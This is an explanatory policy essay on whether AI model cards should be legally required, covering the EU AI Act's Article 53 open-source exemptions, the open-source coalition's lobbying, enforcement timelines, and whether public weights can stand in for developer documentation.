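California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already requires developers to disclose safety risks, but Chae and colleagues note that it mainly applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nearly all models on the Hub were trained with far less compute.

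### The case against a legal requirement

The most obvious objection is the burden on volunteers. At 40 minutes each, cards for the 42,859 models that lacked one in October 2022 would have taken about 28,600 hours, or 14 people working full time for a year. That estimate is for an experienced employee and covers only the writing. Testing a model for bias takes much longer, and the Hub now has about 40 times as many models. A hobbyist who risks a fine for an incomplete card may decide not to publish the model at all.

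Another worry is that required cards could become a box-ticking exercise. Chae and colleagues cite research on mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices, which often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that people who read model cards have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers. This is a good answer for developers, but Hugging Face also wants cards to serve policymakers and people affected by a model, many of whom are in much the same position as a consumer reading a privacy notice.

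There is some evidence of box-ticking on the Hub itself. Some dataset cards have the suggested headings with nothing under them. Erfan and colleagues found a description for 99.99% of models but a meaningful one for only 0.22%, although their software may have supplied some of the filler. A law that only required each section to exist would probably lead to more empty or meaningless sections. Checking whether a section is true and useful takes inspectors with technical skills, and they cost money too.

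Legislators might also fix a template too early. The 2018 proposal had no separate section for the other AI models that helped to train a model, for example by generating its training text. Chae and colleagues now consider this one of the most important things to disclose. Authors also add sections that the template lacks. Yang and colleagues found that a third of dataset cards had one on how to use the data. Mamirov and colleagues doubt that a single worldwide legal standard could keep up with the technology, and fear that governments would agree only on the weakest version. They are no more hopeful about voluntary guidelines, which give developers little incentive to improve. They propose a common list of 20 to 30 essential fields instead.

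A legislature could avoid some of these problems by naming the topics a card must cover and leaving the format to a standard that experts can revise. It could also limit the duty to widely used models. A duty to report tests and known failures would change much more than a duty merely to publish a card, since almost all of those models already have one.

Requiring cards only for models above a certain number of downloads would exempt most volunteers, but when a developer writes a card, nobody knows how popular the model will become. Downloads are also a poor measure of potential harm. A model with 50 downloads can do more harm in one hospital than a popular model that thousands of people try at home.

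## The EU AI Act's open-source exemptions and the argument that openness replaces disclosure

In June 2023, while European legislators were deciding which developers would have to document their models, Parliament adopted a draft that put duties on every provider of a foundation model, including volunteers who gave their models away. The following month, six organizations responded with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They were Hugging Face, EleutherAI, the code-sharing site GitHub, LAION (a non-profit that publishes image datasets), and two groups that promote open licensing and policy, Creative Commons and Open Future.

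### What the coalition asked for

Hugging Face's *Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act* lists the coalition's five requests. The coalition wanted the Act to define "AI components", because Parliament's draft exempted open-source components without saying what they were. It wanted legislators to make clear that developers would not come under the Act just by collaborating on components and posting them in public repositories. It supported Parliament's plan for an AI Office and wanted the office to work with open-source developers. It asked for a research exception that allowed limited testing in real-world conditions, since public demos help people find a model's faults. It also wanted the duties on foundation models to depend on how people developed and used the models.

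The last request concerned Article 28b of Parliament's draft, and the coalition had practical objections to four of its duties. The biggest obstacle was a quality management system, which typically requires a final product and staff who know both the law and the technology. A duty to involve independent experts might force volunteers to hire auditors, although outsiders can already examine an open model. Volunteers usually train on other people's computers, so they can't accurately log the energy used. It was also unclear who would keep a model's documentation for ten years, since the developer might be a group of volunteers with no legal entity, as EleutherAI itself had been for nearly three years.

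The coalition accepted baseline duties of transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment for all foundation models put into service or made available on the market, rather than asking for a blanket exemption. It proposed that the more demanding duties apply only to models that were commercially deployed or passed some threshold. The baseline included the paragraph on independent experts, even though the coalition had just criticized it.

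This concession may be smaller than it looks, because the coalition's second request was that posting a model in a public repository not count as putting it on the market. A group that did nothing else with its model might therefore have had none of the baseline duties.

### What the Act requires

The final Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text. Providers of these models have four main duties:

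1. Write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
2. Give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template.

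Article 53(2) exempts providers from the first two duties for models released under a free and open-source licence, if the parameters, the architecture and information on usage are public. This exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. Article 54 excuses qualifying open-source providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

The Act's recitals, which explain its reasoning but impose no duties, give the case for the exemption. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 102*, a general-purpose model under an open licence should be considered highly transparent if its parameters, architecture information and usage information are public. Developers must still summarise the training content and have a copyright policy because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, releasing a model openly does not necessarily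 reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

*Recital 89* of the EU AI Act says that developers of open-source tools and components other than general-purpose models "should be encouraged" to adopt model cards and datasheets. Under European law, this documentation therefore remains voluntary for most of what is on the Hub.

Article 53(2) waives one document that regulators can request and another written for companies building on the model. Neither was meant for the public. The only document that Article 53 requires every provider to publish is a summary of the training content, and this requirement covers both open and closed models. The exemption therefore has little direct effect on the public. Regulators lose a file they could have requested, though they can still request information, and companies building on the model lose a guaranteed explanation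 of it.

Open Future, one of the coalition's signatories, wrote in *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) that the Act adopted the proportional approach of the coalition's paper. The Act does resemble the paper, but that doesn't show that the paper caused the outcome. Parliament's draft already contained exemptions for open-source components before the coalition wrote anything. The Act also requires less than the coalition accepted, which was technical documentation for every foundation model on the market.

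### One model under four sets of facts

Suppose a volunteer group in Europe trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and posts it on the Hub under a standard open-source licence. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the parameters times the tokens, or about 1.7 × 10^23 operations for this model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, so the group's model qualifies.

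The guidelines also treat whoever uploads a model as the provider responsible for it, so Hugging Face is not the provider of models that others upload to its site. In a collaboration, the provider is usually the coordinator.

A noncommercial group might argue that it isn't a provider, because the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. But the guidelines list a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, which is close to the opposite of what the coalition wanted. They leave the details to case-by-case assessment. The table assumes that the Act applies.

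| What the group publishes | Technical documentation and information for companies building on the model | Copyright policy and training-content summary | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, its architecture and usage information | Not required | Required | Nothing further |
| The same model without usage information | Required | Required | Nothing further |
| A model with systemic risk | Required | Required | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack |
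| A small film-review classifier | Not required | Not required | The Act encourages a model card |

The second row matters most for model cards. Under the guidelines, usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. An open-source developer who wants the exemption therefore has to publish something like a short model card. Few Hub cards had a limitations section in 2022, although most of the models they described were probably too small to be general-purpose. The usage information doesn't have to include test results or an account of bias, so the card could still leave out the parts developers find hardest to write.

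To reach the third row through compute alone, the group would need more than 10^25 operations, about 60 times as many as it used. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models. Few volunteer groups are likely to reach the third row, but large companies that release their weights may.

The classifier in the last row isn't general-purpose. If a company built a similar classifier into a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, it would have duties for that system. The volunteers would not have to sign an agreement to help the company comply if they had released the classifier under a free and open-source licence.

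Other people will probably fine-tune the group's model, and most of them will have no obligations under Article 53. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, here about 5.6 × 10^22 operations. Even then, the documentation needs to cover only the changes.

### Which models count as open source

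Open-washing means claiming that a model is open while withholding something an open model should include. The Act gives companies a new reason to do it, because calling a model open source could exempt them from some documentation requirements.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. Meta has described its Llama models as open source, but they probably don't qualify, because their licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

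The developer can't charge for the model either. Dual licensing, free for academics but not for businesses, counts as charging, and so does offering the model only on the developer's own site with paid advertisements. Optional paid support is allowed as long as the model remains free without it.

OpenRAIL licences, such as BLOOM's, are harder to classify. Kate Downing argued, in a critique cited by Open Future, that the Act's definition of an open licence did not account for them. The later Commission guidelines allow restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. BLOOM's ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime would probably be allowed. Its ban on medical advice is less certain to be allowed, since it covers harmless as well as dangerous advice.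 The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

These conditions deal with licences and prices, so a developer can meet all of them while keeping its training data secret, apart from the required summary. The Act would treat the developer's model as open source, though many people in the open-source community would not.

### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

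The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a volunteer group with no turnover, the maximum would be €15 million, although the Commission promises a proportionate approach in its guidelines.

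The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. These companies could use the channel to report an "open-source" model that came without usage information.

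A provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. This deadline would apply to BLOOM if the Act covers it. If information about the training data no longer exists, the provider can explain this in its summary.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026 (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), doesn't amend Article 53, so the exemption remains in place. It rewords the rule on agreements between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, but keeps the exception for open-source components other than general-purpose models. It also lets more companies use a simplified documentation form, but only for high-risk systems.

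### Whether public weights can replace documentation

Recital 102 relies on an argument that applies well beyond European law. If a model's weights (its trained parameters) are public, anyone with the hardware can run it, and some people will test it and publish the flaws they find. Legally required documentation from the developer would then add little, and outsiders' tests may be more trustworthy than the developer's own account.

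Good evidence supports parts of this argument. The coalition describes how researchers cleared up confusion over reported benchmark results, which they could do only because they had the exact models and evaluation software. Mistakes are much harder to catch when a company reports a score for a model that nobody else can run.

The coalition accepted only part of this argument. In its paper, it pointed out that the training data, training code and evaluation data all affect how a system behaves and "are not immediately apparent from inspecting the final AI system". This makes documentation more important for AI than for ordinary software, where the source code is usually enough. The coalition also wrote that openness alone would not ensure good outcomes, and that AI needs standards, oversight and clear liability for harm.

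One of its own examples is Lensa, an app that turned people's photographs into illustrations and produced sexualized images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an open image model trained on LAION's public dataset. A reporter searched that dataset and found specific images that encouraged the behaviour. With only the weights, the reporter could have shown that the app sexualized women, but would have had great difficulty tracing this to particular training images.

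The same problem affects test scores. Suppose the volunteers' language model gets 85% on a published medical exam. Anyone can download the model and confirm the score. But if the exam questions were in the training text, the model may have memorized the answers, and the score would be a poor guide to how it handles new questions. Statistical tests can give hints of this, but someone with a searchable copy of the data could check directly whether the questions were there.

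The argument also assumes that somebody runs the tests. This is reasonable for a model with millions of downloads but not for most models on the Hub, which few people ever use. Even with a popular model, a hundred companies might each have to discover a weakness that the developer could have warned them about in one paragraph.

Public weights are therefore a good substitute for a developer's claims about behaviour that others can measure, as long as they do, but they don't adequately replace records of where the data came from, what the developer removed, how much energy training took and which uses the developer had in mind.

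### Do open developers disclose more anyway?

The exemption would matter less if open-source developers routinely published these records, but Open Future argued in March 2024 that they don't. It criticised legislators for acting as if access to datasets could be taken for granted, and said the releases of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral showed that "no such norms exist".

This goes a little too far. BigScience and EleutherAI had published or documented their data in detail, as the makers of Olmo 3 and Apertus did later. Falcon is also an odd example, because the coalition paper that Open Future signed had cited Falcon and its dataset as an open project that followed EleutherAI's lead. Universities, non-profits and volunteers have a norm of disclosing data, but it is much weaker among the companies whose open-weight models most people use.

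Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the December 2025 edition of the index that once marked down BLOOMZ, supports this more modest conclusion. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average score was 41. The five companies with open-weight models scored higher as a group than the eight with closed models, both overall and in every area the index covers.

Individual companies' scores differ widely from these averages. IBM, which releases its weights, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, and Meta joined them in the bottom half after losing 29 points in a year. xAI and Midjourney, both closed, came last with 14 each. The open group has only five companies, so its average would have been almost 13 points lower if IBM had scored the same as DeepSeek.

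The difference may come from IBM's customers rather than from openness. They are mostly businesses, and in the index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose much more than the rest. Business customers may demand documentation whether or not they can download the model.

Environmental information is a useful test of whether openness can replace disclosure, because nobody can work out from a model's weights how much electricity its developer used. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* names ten companies that disclosed none of the key information on energy, carbon or water. Three of them, AI21 Labs, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were in the open-weight group. The AI Act also exempts qualifying open-source models from the technical documentation that covers energy consumption.

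The index covers only large or well-funded companies, so it can't show how EleutherAI or a university would score. But these companies' models reach far more people, and some of the companies are the most likely to benefit from an exemption meant for volunteers.

### Open data and the burden on small groups

Supporters of the exemption can reply that the problem is closed data, and that fully open projects already offer something better than a mandatory summary. Anyone can search ROOTS, BLOOM's training data, for a particular name, website or test question. A summary written to a template will rarely show whether the data contains something that specific.

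This is a good argument for exempting projects that open their data. The Act's exemption doesn't depend on data, though, so a developer gains nothing under Article 53(2) by releasing it. Legislators could have limited the exemption to developers who publish their training data or make it searchable. A strict requirement to publish would have excluded BLOOM, because much of ROOTS isn't public, but a requirement to make the data searchable would not.

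The other reply, about the burden on small groups, is persuasive for the duties that the coalition singled out, such as quality management and energy logging, but weaker for a description of the data and the tests, which the developers know better than anyone. The coalition wrote that detailed documentation is "necessary for any successful open source project", since new contributors and users depend on it. If so, a duty to provide it should add fairly little work for a well-run project.

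The Act's compute threshold also excludes most hobbyists. Training the 7-billion-parameter model described above would take roughly 117,000 hours on one H100 graphics processor, assuming it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $230,000. A group with that much computing could probably spare a few days to document its data and test results.

However, a project's computing may come from a grant that includes no money for anything else, as it did for many of EleutherAI's models. Keeping the documents up to date is also harder than writing them, because volunteers leave and projects end. BLOOM's model card, for example, is outdated.
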